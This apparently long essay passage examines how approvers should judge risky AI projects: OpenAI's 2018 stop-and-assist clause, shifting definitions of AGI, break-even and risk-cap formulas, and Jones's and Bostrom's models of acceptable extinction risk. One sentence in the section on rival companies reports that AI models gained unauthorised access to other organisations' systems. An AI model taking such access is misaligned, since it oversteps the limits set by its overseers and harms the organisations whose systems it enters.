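Adding safety to the goal removes that absurdity, but the developer must then say which harms count and for how long. A model could pass its test and still help someone make a weapon two years later. A safe model could also be useless if it does well on the test but never leads to a better drug for patients. Companies can also quietly drop safety from their stated goals. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI eventually removed "safely" from the statement.

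A return on investment is the easiest goal to measure, and the least relevant to the people at risk. The developer may earn its money back before the harm appears, or the harm may fall entirely on others. When OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) in October 2025, California's attorney general tried to keep this goal out of safety decisions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the corporation's directors must consider only its mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests. But OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which oversees safety, now has a financial reason to prefer speed. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the nonprofit will receive extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

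Benefit to humanity is the goal that could justify putting strangers at risk, and the leading AI companies say they pursue it. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) collects their statements: Google DeepMind wants "to benefit humanity", OpenAI owes its main duty "to humanity", and Anthropic's legal purpose is "the long-term benefit of humanity". But nobody can observe what would have happened without the project, so a developer can almost always claim that the project made things better. An approver should still choose this goal, and then require the developer to name observable results that would show the project had achieved it.

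### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

At least one AI company has published a success threshold. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI stated its mission as making sure that everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

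A success condition normally stops a project that is too likely to fail, whereas OpenAI's clause would stop OpenAI because somebody else was likely to succeed. The clause still depends on an estimate of success, and OpenAI left most of that estimate undefined.

The charter does not specify what the other project must succeed at. The clause is about a project that comes close to "building AGI", so success could mean building it. It could also mean building it safely, because the mission is about AGI that benefits everyone. Suppose a rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and a 70% chance of making it safe if it does. Its chance of building AGI is above one half, but its chance of building safe AGI is only 0.60 × 0.70 = 42%.

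Both readings have drawbacks. If success means building AGI, OpenAI would have to help a project with a substantial chance of disaster, although its help might make disaster less likely. If success means building safe AGI, OpenAI could keep racing against a rival that will probably build AGI and may well build it unsafely, which is close to the situation the clause was meant to prevent.

The charter also doesn't say who would decide whether a competitor was close enough and trustworthy enough to deserve OpenAI's help. Presumably OpenAI's own leaders would, and they would have strong reasons to decide that it was not. OpenAI didn't say what evidence would count, either. A rival's chances depend heavily on unreleased models and plans that it keeps secret. The rival might reveal them while negotiating an agreement, but the charter doesn't provide for negotiations before the trigger is met.

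The words "before we do" leave another gap. In a close race, every company may believe it will finish first, and then none of them has to stop. The clause works best when one project is far ahead, but that is also when a race is least likely.

### The argument that the clause already applied

By March 2026, OpenAI faced an argument that this condition had been met and that the company should stop competing. The argument holds only if AGI is more likely than not within two years, a rival is closer to it than OpenAI is, and that rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious.

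The timing later became easier to defend. By September, according to Not For Private Gain, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told an interviewer that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. But if OpenAI expected to build AGI within months, it could also reply that nobody else was going to get there first.

The rival's character is harder to establish. Anthropic's legal purpose makes it an obvious candidate, but Google DeepMind describes its mission in similar terms, and a mission statement is weak evidence of how a company behaves. Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic's models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though it considers OpenAI's incident more serious.

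OpenAI could also point out that it had called the two-year test only a "typical" condition that "might" apply. The argument was a good reason to demand an answer from OpenAI, but the promise was worded too loosely for the argument to show that OpenAI had broken it.

### New principles beside the old charter

On 26 April 2026, Altman set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles* (2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They do not include the promise to stop and assist. In the closest passage, Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to sufficiently solve serious problems before it proceeds further.

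This is broader than the old clause in one respect, because it could apply even if OpenAI were in the lead. But it no longer includes a promise to stop competing with anyone, and it gives no probability or period that an outsider could check. Altman also promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he does not mention the old clause or explain its absence.

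Euronews (2026) compared the two documents as older and newer versions of the same thing. OpenAI has encouraged that reading. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described the five new principles as the ones that guide its work.

In September 2026, however, Not For Private Gain found that the charter was still on OpenAI's website and still contained the clause. In the 2025 memorandum, OpenAI committed to the California Attorney General that its new public benefit corporation (PBC) would keep publishing the charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". A lawyer in the office of Delaware's attorney general, which also reviewed the restructuring, called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

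The practical effect of this concession is less clear. The memorandum requires 21 days' notice to the attorney general before the nonprofit consents to certain changes in the corporation's "Delaware charter". That term refers to its certificate of incorporation, a separate legal document from the 2018 charter, which the notice rule does not mention. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that the promise to stop and assist would legally bind the corporation only if it were in the certificate. The certificate does not contain it. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute under the memorandum. It could fairly easily order OpenAI to restore a missing page to its website, but ordering the company to help a competitor would be much harder, because the judge would first have to supply the definitions that OpenAI left out.

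OpenAI therefore has two public sets of principles, only one of which contains the promise. In September, Not For Private Gain asked the company to say in its first annual report on its mission whether it still stood by the promise and how it was preparing to keep it.

OpenAI seems to have warmed to competition in the meantime. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that commercial competition speeds up progress, gives people more choice and makes it harder for a few companies to gather too much power. This is compatible with the charter, which objects only to a race late in development, but a company that thinks AGI is months away is already at that stage.

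### Redefining success after the fact

The meaning of AGI has also changed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the changes through OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived.

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the only public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's charter, which required systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A 2023 agreement reportedly treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. On 27 April 2026, one day after Altman published the new principles, they announced that OpenAI's payments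 to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

OpenAI negotiated these changes before it had declared AGI, so it was not moving a target it had already missed. The 2023 definition was also more precise, but it was based on financial return instead of capability. A system could earn $100 billion without outperforming people at most work, or outperform them and earn much less.

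OpenAI's next step was closer to redefining AGI after the fact. On 3 September Brockman ended a briefing on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked about AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The technology site Tech Trenches, which cites Axios for these remarks, objects that the launch materials did not show how Astra met the charter's definition. OpenAI could be right to call Astra AGI, but nobody can disprove the claim if AGI is a spiritual concept.

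A whole mission can shift in a similar way. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, when the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. Brockman once drew this distinction when he said "our goal is to make sure it goes well for the world", a remark quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. A company that forgets the distinction could build a dangerous system and think it had fulfilled its mission. When OpenAI (2025) wrote on its tenth anniversary that it had "a shot to succeed at our mission", it gave readers no way to tell later whether it had failed.

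Freedom to choose the goal afterwards can make a weak project look strong. Suppose a developer has four possible goals, each with a 30% chance of success, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance of reaching at least one is

1 − 0.70⁴ = 1 − 0.24 = 76%

A developer that names its goal in advance has a 30% chance of success, but one that chooses its goal after seeing the results can claim success about 75% of the time. Real goals usually succeed or fail together, which reduces this advantage but rarely eliminates it.

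Redefining success also makes the developer's track record misleading. Suppose a developer has ten projects approved, each with an estimated 80% chance of success. Only five reach their stated goals, but the developer gives three of the others new goals and reports eight successes. Its estimates now look accurate, and the next approver will trust them. Sincere people can do this too. Neilsen counts a weakened Russia as a kind of success for Ukraine, which may be fair, but a government that first named that aim after losing territory would deserve some suspicion.

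### A form of words

The remedy is to write down the goal, the date, the measure and what counts as failure before the work begins, and to name someone other than the developer as the judge. A general form would be:

> The project will achieve [goal] by [date], as shown by [measure] and judged by [named body]. If it does not, it has failed, whatever else it achieves. If it causes [listed harms] at any time, it has failed catastrophically, even if it reaches its goal.

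For the medicine model, the developer might write:

> By 31 December 2030, at least two medicines designed with the model will have entered human trials for diseases that have no effective treatment. A panel chosen by the approver will check the trial registers and decide whether these medicines would probably have reached trials by then without the model. If there are fewer than two such medicines, the project has failed. If anyone uses the model to help make a biological weapon, before or after that date, the project has failed catastrophically.

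The panel asks what would have happened without the model, which ties the measure to benefit. Answering requires judgement, but at least the developer is not the one making it. Entering trials is also an imperfect sign of benefit, because many medicines fail in trials. The approver could wait for proof that patients recover, but the date would then have to be much later. The date applies only to the benefits. If it also applied to harm, a weapon made in 2031 would not count against the project.

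A team that discovers a better use for its model should be free to pursue it. Altman values adaptability because AI is unpredictable, and a developer might object to fixed goals for the same reason. But when the goal changes, the developer should propose the new one with a new estimate, and the approver should decide again whether the risk is worth taking. The original goal should still be recorded as met or missed.

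OpenAI could repair its clause in the same way. It could ask an outside panel to judge every January whether a named rival project had a better than even chance of building AGI within two years. The panel would need a list of jobs the system must do better than experienced workers, and a safety review it must pass. If the panel said yes, OpenAI would stop training competing models within 30 days, whether or not it expected to finish first. If the project then missed the two-year deadline or failed the review, OpenAI could resume. The weakness is that the panel would need to see the rival's unreleased models, and the rival might refuse to show them.

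## Working out how likely success must be

Once a developer has written down its goal, the approver can work out how likely the project must be to achieve it. The required probability varies between projects because it depends on how valuable success would be, how much harm a catastrophe would do, and how many of the possible failures would be catastrophic.

### The break-even probability

The calculation needs four quantities:

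- B, the value of success
- H, the harm a catastrophic failure would do
- K, the cost of the project, which somebody pays whatever happens
- f, the share of failures that are catastrophic

If p is the chance of success, the project fails with probability 1 − p and causes a catastrophe with probability (1 − p) × f. Its expected value is

p × B − (1 − p) × f × H − K

The project breaks even when this comes to zero. Solving for p shows that it is worth doing only if

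p > (K + f × H) / (B + f × H)

The top of the fraction is the expected loss from a project that is certain to fail. The bottom is the difference in value between certain failure and certain success.

Suppose that success is worth 100 points, a catastrophe costs 1,000 and the project itself costs 5. (Earlier examples charged 10 points for a harmless failure and nothing for the effort behind a success, so their totals differ slightly from the ones here.)

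| Share of failures that are catastrophic | Calculation | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 / 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 15 / 110 | 14% |
| Half | 505 / 600 | 84% |

The value of success is the same in all three rows, but the chance of success that the project needs rises from 5% to 84%. A developer whose failures are catastrophic half the time could therefore strengthen its case more by containing them than by raising its chance of success. A project with a 20% chance of success would become worthwhile if better safeguards made 99 out of 100 failures harmless.

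The formula also shows why an 80% chance of success was enough for project A in the first section but not for project B. Only one in twenty of project A's failures was catastrophic, so its break-even probability is 37%. Three in four of project B's failures were catastrophic, so its break-even probability is 89%.

The values matter as much as the probabilities. If a catastrophe does 100,000 points of harm instead of 1,000, the break-even probability is 91% even when only one failure in a hundred is catastrophic. When half of all failures are catastrophic, raising the value of success from 100 to 1,000 lowers the break-even probability from 84% to 34%. A developer can therefore pass the test by promising larger benefits, even if its project is no more likely to succeed, so an approver has to check the promised benefits too. An approver who gives extra weight to harm that falls on outsiders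 can multiply H by that weight.

### Why a 50% threshold ranks projects wrongly

Consider two projects with the original values. One has a 20% chance of success and no chance of catastrophe:

(0.20 × 100) − 5 = +15

The other has a 90% chance of success, but every failure is catastrophic:

(0.90 × 100) − (0.10 × 1,000) − 5 = −15

As with projects B and C in the first section, a 50% threshold approves the wrong project. No threshold can approve only the better project, because it is more likely to fail than the other. A 20% threshold admits both, and a 95% threshold excludes both.

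The approver could instead start from the chance of catastrophe. If r is that chance, the project is worth doing only if

r < (p × B − K) / H

With the same values, a project with an 80% chance of success is worthwhile if its risk of catastrophe is below 7.5%. If the chance of success is 20%, the risk must be below 1.5%. These limits come from invented values, but some researchers have tried to derive a limit for advanced AI from values people might actually hold.

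### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, uses two models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) to ask how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth.

In the simpler model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, about five times the historical rate in the United States, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of death is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% that another year of AI adds, so society should continue. As people get richer, they value their lives more highly relative to extra consumption. Society should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% risk is then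 equivalent to losing the 10% gained.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Economists describe this with a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion, written γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, however rich that person already is. When γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can lift it above. The results differ enormously:

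| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% higher | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% higher | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the risk from another year of use is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, and the year still adds only 10%. Society should therefore not use the AI at all, for any of the three values of γ. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", and nobody can yet measure the real risk well enough to tell 1% from 2%. That difference matters because the model supports forty years of use at 1%.

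Jones's second model is closer to an approver's decision. Society faces the whole risk at once, when it adopts the technology, and the question is how large that risk can be. The cut-off is

1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with successful AI)

This is a special case of the break-even formula in which the project costs nothing, every failure is catastrophic, and a catastrophe destroys all the welfare people would have had without AI. Jones calculates the cut-off for an AI that only raises growth to 10%, and for one that also halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

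| γ | Highest acceptable risk: faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk: faster growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even unlimited wealth hardly changes the cautious results. If AI made consumption infinite overnight but did not lengthen lives, the cut-off would rise only to 7.1% when γ is 2, and to 2.6% when it is 3, because people near the ceiling on wellbeing gain little from more money. Longer life is different. Jones says it comes "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both change a person's chance of being alive.

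This makes the kind of benefit more important to an approver than its size. A developer who promises to make everyone rich can justify a risk of perhaps 2% to 5% if γ is 2 or 3. One who also promises to double lifespans can justify more than 25%. The evidence for the second promise should be correspondingly strong, since most of the justified risk depends on it.

Jones leaves out some considerations that would lower the cut-offs. His calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he acknowledges that many people would disagree. He also leaves out the possibility of delaying AI until it is safer. Houlden (2024) tried to add pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension of Jones's work. In August 2025 Houlden reported that, because of an error, the code behind the table of pauses had found solutions that were only locally the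 best. With the corrected code, pausing was the best choice in some of the cases.

### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risk of human extinction, reaches far higher figures in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people alive today would benefit from launching superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans. He compares launching it to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, because the patient might die on the operating table but will certainly die without treatment. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

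His simplest model offers two choices: launch now or never launch. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left to live, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. People at that age have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and someone who faced that risk indefinitely would live for about 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. With x as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

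(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. Put the other way round, the launch needs only a 2.9% chance of success.

The model assumes that only people now alive matter, that everyone receives the new medicine, and that a person's thousandth year of life is worth as much as their next year. It also assumes that superintelligence is the only way to live much longer. The result depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest risk worth taking would fall to 33%.

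Readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to the 97% figure. Bostrom replied that the model was not meant to show that such a risk is "acceptable". It shows only that, if the assumptions hold, launching would increase life expectancy at any risk below 97%. He said he had picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily" to answer critics of AI who claimed or implied the opposite. The paper also says that its analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

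The distinction is sound, but the paper makes it easy to miss. The table with the 97% figure is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", and the abstract says that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting".

### What changes when waiting is possible

The 97% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the only choice is to launch now or never. A patient who can wait for a better surgeon should not have the operation today just because it is better than no operation. Bostrom's later models allow for waiting. Each year of delay gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but in that year about 2.5% of the people who could have benefited die of something else. The best time to launch is when another year's gain in safety would no longer make up for those deaths.

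His formula implies that people should stop waiting when the risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

where m₀ is the annual death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and s measures how fast safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, s is about 0.105 and the stopping point is about 19%. If the risk halves every year, it is about 3%. The lifespans are the same ones that produced the 97% figure, so the difference comes entirely from being able to wait.

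If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is a little over nine years. If it starts at 20%, the best delay is only eight months, because the risk is already close to the level at which it is best to launch. The best delay is also short when safety work progresses very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. If safety work makes no progress, launching immediately is still the best choice in the model, even at a 95% risk.

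Valuing distant years less also has a large effect. Even if people can choose only between launching now and never, counting each year as worth 3% less than the year before lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97% to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are then too far away to count for much. Bostrom's fuller models combine this discount with a better quality of life after the launch and a preference for safer bets. In these models, with a starting risk of 50%, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 21% if it falls by 10% a year, or to about 4% if it halves every year.

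Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once developers have the actual system to study, and then to slow down as they solve the easier problems. In his example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next year, then at 5% or 10% a year for several years. The best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is a reason for an approver to judge release separately from training. The plan also assumes that the system does no harm during the pause, which the incidents at OpenAI in 2026 make hard to take for granted.

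### Objections to the calculation

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this especially strange because Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that readers may take the results as advice while Bostrom remains free to disown them. In the online discussion, Bostrom said he would not argue that only living people count, and that this isn't the view he would endorse after considering everything. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can make progress by working out one part at a time.

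A small concern for future people changes Bostrom's results considerably. One reader reran the basic timing model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. Every launch in Bostrom's table was then delayed by at least four more years. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay grew from eight months to eleven years. People alive today could still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. The reader called the method crude, and the 10% is arbitrary, but few parents would consider it too much to give up for their descendants.

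Concern for the future does not always favour caution, though. When Jones gives more weight to later generations, the cut-off for an AI that brings infinite wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1% (with γ at 2), because extinction would destroy more of what matters. If the AI also halves the death rate, the cut-off rises from about 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. But the calculation assumes that a society that turns down AI will never reduce its death rate in any other way, which seems unlikely over the very long future Jones is considering.

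Counting all future people fully could also require people alive now to make almost unlimited sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments cannot base policy on an argument with that implication. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. Jones (2025) supports this with a rough calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* At the usual value placed on a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. In most cases Jones models, spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing. An approver can therefore insist on expensive safeguards without first settling how much future people matter.

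The benefits may also be unequal. One reader asked why Bostrom assumed that everyone would live longer, when perhaps only billionaires could afford it. Suppose that a tenth of the population gets 1,400 years and everyone else still gets 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, so launching raises the average at any risk below 77%. The other nine-tenths would face up to a 77% chance of death and gain nothing. The average doesn't show this, but McMahan's stricter standard for cases where the people who benefit are not the people who suffer would rule out such a launch.

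Bostrom didn't answer that reader, and in his paper he sets aside most questions about who would benefit. But he argues that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, because they have fewer or worse years to lose. That is a serious reason to move quickly, but only if those people receive the treatments.

Another reader noticed a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, a plan certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years would score the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first plan monstrous. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing a random group may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same, and that the plan would leave people with extremely unequal lives. Both replies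 are reasonable, but they depend on moral considerations that the formula leaves out, which is a good reason not to rely on the formula alone.

There may also be safer ways to live longer. Readers suggested ordinary research on ageing, and cryonics, which preserves people after death in the hope that someone can revive them later. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait. He thinks cryonics faces major social obstacles and notes that research on ageing has been slow, although less advanced AI might speed it up. The paper examines the effect of a fall in death rates before the launch but, as one critic pointed out, never estimates how likely that is.

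The omission greatly affects how long people should wait. Suppose that ordinary medicine raised the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 200. In the basic timing model, with risk falling by 10% a year, people should then wait until the risk was about 4% instead of 19%. The 97% figure would fall only to 86%, so an approver who compared only now with never would hardly notice the difference. Under the requirement of necessity, if narrower AI tools could provide much of the same benefit with less danger, the developer has to explain why it needs the more dangerous system.

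Finally, the heart patient agrees to the operation, whereas Häggström points out that Bostrom does not discuss the consent of the people at risk in his paper. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that his analysis can inform the decision regardless of who ought to make it.

### A success threshold, a risk cap, or both

A risk cap is a maximum permitted probability of catastrophic failure, whatever the chance of success. Jones's cut-offs are examples of risk caps, since he derives each from stated values and then compares it with the actual risk. The table below applies a 50% success threshold and a 1% risk cap to five invented projects. Success again adds 100 points, a catastrophe subtracts 1,000, and undertaking any project subtracts 5.

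| Project | Success | Catastrophe | Expected value | 50% threshold | 1% cap | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine model | 80% | 1% | +65 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Safe long shot | 20% | 0% | +15 | Reject | Approve | Reject |
| Dangerous favourite | 90% | 10% | −15 | Approve | Reject | Reject |
| Poor prospect | 3% | 0.5% | −7 | Reject | Approve | Reject |
| Strong but risky | 95% | 2% | +70 | Approve | Reject | Reject |

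The worst error that results from using the threshold is approving the dangerous favourite. To limit the risk of catastrophe to 1% using only a minimum chance of success, the approver would have to set that minimum at 99%, which would exclude all five projects.

The cap rules out the dangerous favourite but allows the poor prospect, which exposes outsiders to a small risk for almost no chance of a benefit. A success condition is meant to prevent such projects. Applying both rules excludes both bad projects, but it also excludes the safe long shot and the strong but risky project.

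Most of the trouble with the combined rule comes from the 50% figure, which nobody derived from anything. Once the approver has chosen a risk cap, it can calculate the success threshold instead. A project that uses the whole of a cap r is worth doing only if

p > (K + r × H) / B

With a 1% cap, this gives a threshold of 15 / 100, or 15%. The medicine model and the safe long shot would pass both rules, and both bad projects would be rejected. Any project that passes both has a positive expected value, provided the assumed values are right. The threshold could be lower for projects with less risk, down to 5% for those with none.

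The combined rule still rejects the strong but risky project, which has the highest expected value of the five. An approver could avoid this by dropping the cap and using expected value alone, but the decision would then depend on how much the developer says success is worth. If the developer of the dangerous favourite claimed 150 points instead of 100, the project's expected value would rise from −15 to +30. A large enough promised benefit can make almost any risk look worthwhile, as Bostrom's example of 1,400 years illustrates. The cap stays the same whatever the developer promises, which is its main advantage when benefits are uncertain and the people at risk are not the ones making the promise.

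A cap on risk does harm when it blocks a project with genuine benefits. Nobody would forbid a dying patient an operation because it carried a 2% risk of death. Bostrom accepts that allowing superintelligence only once it meets safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but he doubts anyone could write the criteria precisely enough. He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. An approver can reduce this danger by treating the cap as a reason to wait and reconsider, so that a project rejected at a 2% risk can return once its developer has reduced the risk. If the treatments work, people will still die during the delay, but in Bostrom's models waiting is often the better choice when safety is improving quickly.

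The cap also has to reflect how bad the catastrophe would be. If it meant losing 100,000 points instead of 1,000, the highest risk worth accepting for the medicine model would be 0.075%, so a 1% cap would be much too high.

An approver also cannot borrow one of Jones's figures. His 1.9% cut-off is the highest extinction risk worth accepting to raise the whole world's growth from 2% to 10% a year, with everyone sharing in the gains. One company's medicine model would provide a tiny fraction of that benefit, so if it could also cause human extinction, the cap on that risk should be far lower, and lower still if the approver expects to make many such decisions.

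## Applying one cut-off to many decisions

A 1% risk cap is less strict than it sounds, because an approver will apply it to many projects, and each approval adds to the chance that at least one of them ends in catastrophe. Seth Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, gives the everyday example of driving to the shop for popcorn and chocolate. Each driver can justify the tiny risk of killing somebody on the way. But if enough people make enough trips, somebody will die, and hardly anyone would knowingly exchange a life for snacks. Cases like this make it hard to state a moral constraint as a probability.

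### Two skiers

Some moral theories contain absolute constraints, which no amount of good can override. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, for instance, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. But a court is never completely certain that a defendant is guilty, so anyone who accepts her rule has to decide how it applies to risk. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three possibilities:

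- Forbid punishment if there is any chance that the defendant is innocent. Courts could then convict nobody.
- Forbid it only if the defendant is certainly innocent. The constraint would then almost never apply.
- Forbid it if the chance of innocence is above a cut-off, such as 10%.

The cut-off looks like the sensible choice, but Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), found a problem with it. In their example, two skiers are heading down a mountain by different paths, and each will start an avalanche that kills ten people unless a marksman shoots him. The marksman's moral theory allows him to kill a murderer but never an innocent person, and he can't tell whether the skiers know what they are doing. Suppose that his cut-off is 10% and that each skier, independently, has a 9% chance of being innocent. He may shoot either one. But if he shoots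 both, the chance that he kills at least one innocent person is

1 − 0.91² = 17%

The theory therefore permits each shot but forbids taking both. Lowering the risk per shot only increases the number of shots needed to reach the cut-off. Huemer imagines a court that convicts only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the cut-off. Over millions of trials, the court would still almost certainly punish an innocent person.

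### Attempts to rescue the cut-off

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that constraints protect individuals, so there is no reason to add together risks to different people. Each skier has a 9% chance of being innocent and dying, and nobody faces the combined 17% risk. This also explains why a large court system can be acceptable even though it will punish some innocent people, since the risk to any one innocent person is small.

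Huemer objects that such a rule can forbid killing one person who might be innocent but allow a massacre. A soldier could end a war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he could let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. With a 10% cut-off for each person, the rule forbids the shot but allows the soldier to destroy the city, because no resident faces more than a 10% chance of death.

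The reply is even less useful for the most dangerous AI systems. If any of several models could kill everyone, each release endangers the same people, so each person bears all the risks. An approver who cares only about individuals still has to add those risks together.

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney first tries to find a cut-off that isn't arbitrary. In his example, a man has tickets to a game this afternoon but may have promised to paint a friend's house then. Keeping a promise matters more to him than any pleasure. If there is at least a 50% chance that he promised, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, and it is hard to think of a good reason to choose the dominated option. If the chance is only 49%, the argument no longer works, because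 the game is slightly more likely than painting to turn out at least as well as enjoying the game without breaking a promise.

Tarsney's argument provides a principled cut-off, but 50% is far too high for serious wrongs. Under that cut-off, a judge could convict a defendant who had a 49% chance of being innocent, and an approver could release a model with a 49% chance of killing everyone. Tarsney treats 50% as the most anyone could allow and leaves room for stricter limits, but he doesn't derive them.

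Tarsney then deals with the skiers by judging each choice separately. If the marksman may shoot each skier, he may shoot both, whatever the combined risk. But if he must either kill both with one bullet or spare both, he faces a single choice with a 17% risk. That is above the cut-off, so he must let twenty people die, although he could have shot both skiers with separate shots. Tarsney admits that this is "extremely counterintuitive". Applied to AI, the same approach would be stricter on a developer that released ten models together than on one that released them a week apart.

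In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that absolutists can answer their critics with ordinary expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Most absolutists avoid this theory. The paper starts from the view that saving one life matters more than preventing any number of mild headaches. Expected utility theory can respect that priority if the value of preventing headaches has a ceiling. Suppose that saving a life is worth 1,000 points, and preventing headaches is never worth more than 10 points, however many people have them. Saving a life for certain then always comes first. A 0.8% chance of saving a life is worth only 8 points, so preventing enough headaches can outweigh it. These values set the cut-off at 1%, because a 1% chance of saving a life is worth 10 points.

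A ceiling also changes what a person should do when the choice comes up twice. Someone who has just prevented a vast number of headaches is already close to 10 points, and preventing more would add almost nothing, so next time they should choose the 0.8% chance of saving a life. The two choices are consistent only because the person takes the first into account when making the second. An approver could reason the same way about a model that slightly improves millions of people's emails. That benefit might justify a very small risk to life once, but not again for every later model that improves emails a little more.

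In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) extends the defence to most theories that critics call absolutist, arguing that these theories don't dictate a single mathematical form. Huemer would rather give up absolute constraints. He says that if the certainty of breaking a constraint has weight W against an act, a probability p of breaking it should have weight p × W. This is close to the extra weight for harm in the proportionality test. Lazar's *In Dubious Battle* also favours weighing over fixed thresholds for decisions about killing.

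Weighing harms against benefits is a better model for an approver than applying a probability cut-off. A cut-off can be a useful summary of how much a harm matters compared with the benefits, but it is only correct for a particular set of decisions, and the approver has to work it out again when the number of decisions changes.

### The Faust parameter

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. (In the legend, Faust sells his soul for knowledge.) Aaronson said that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

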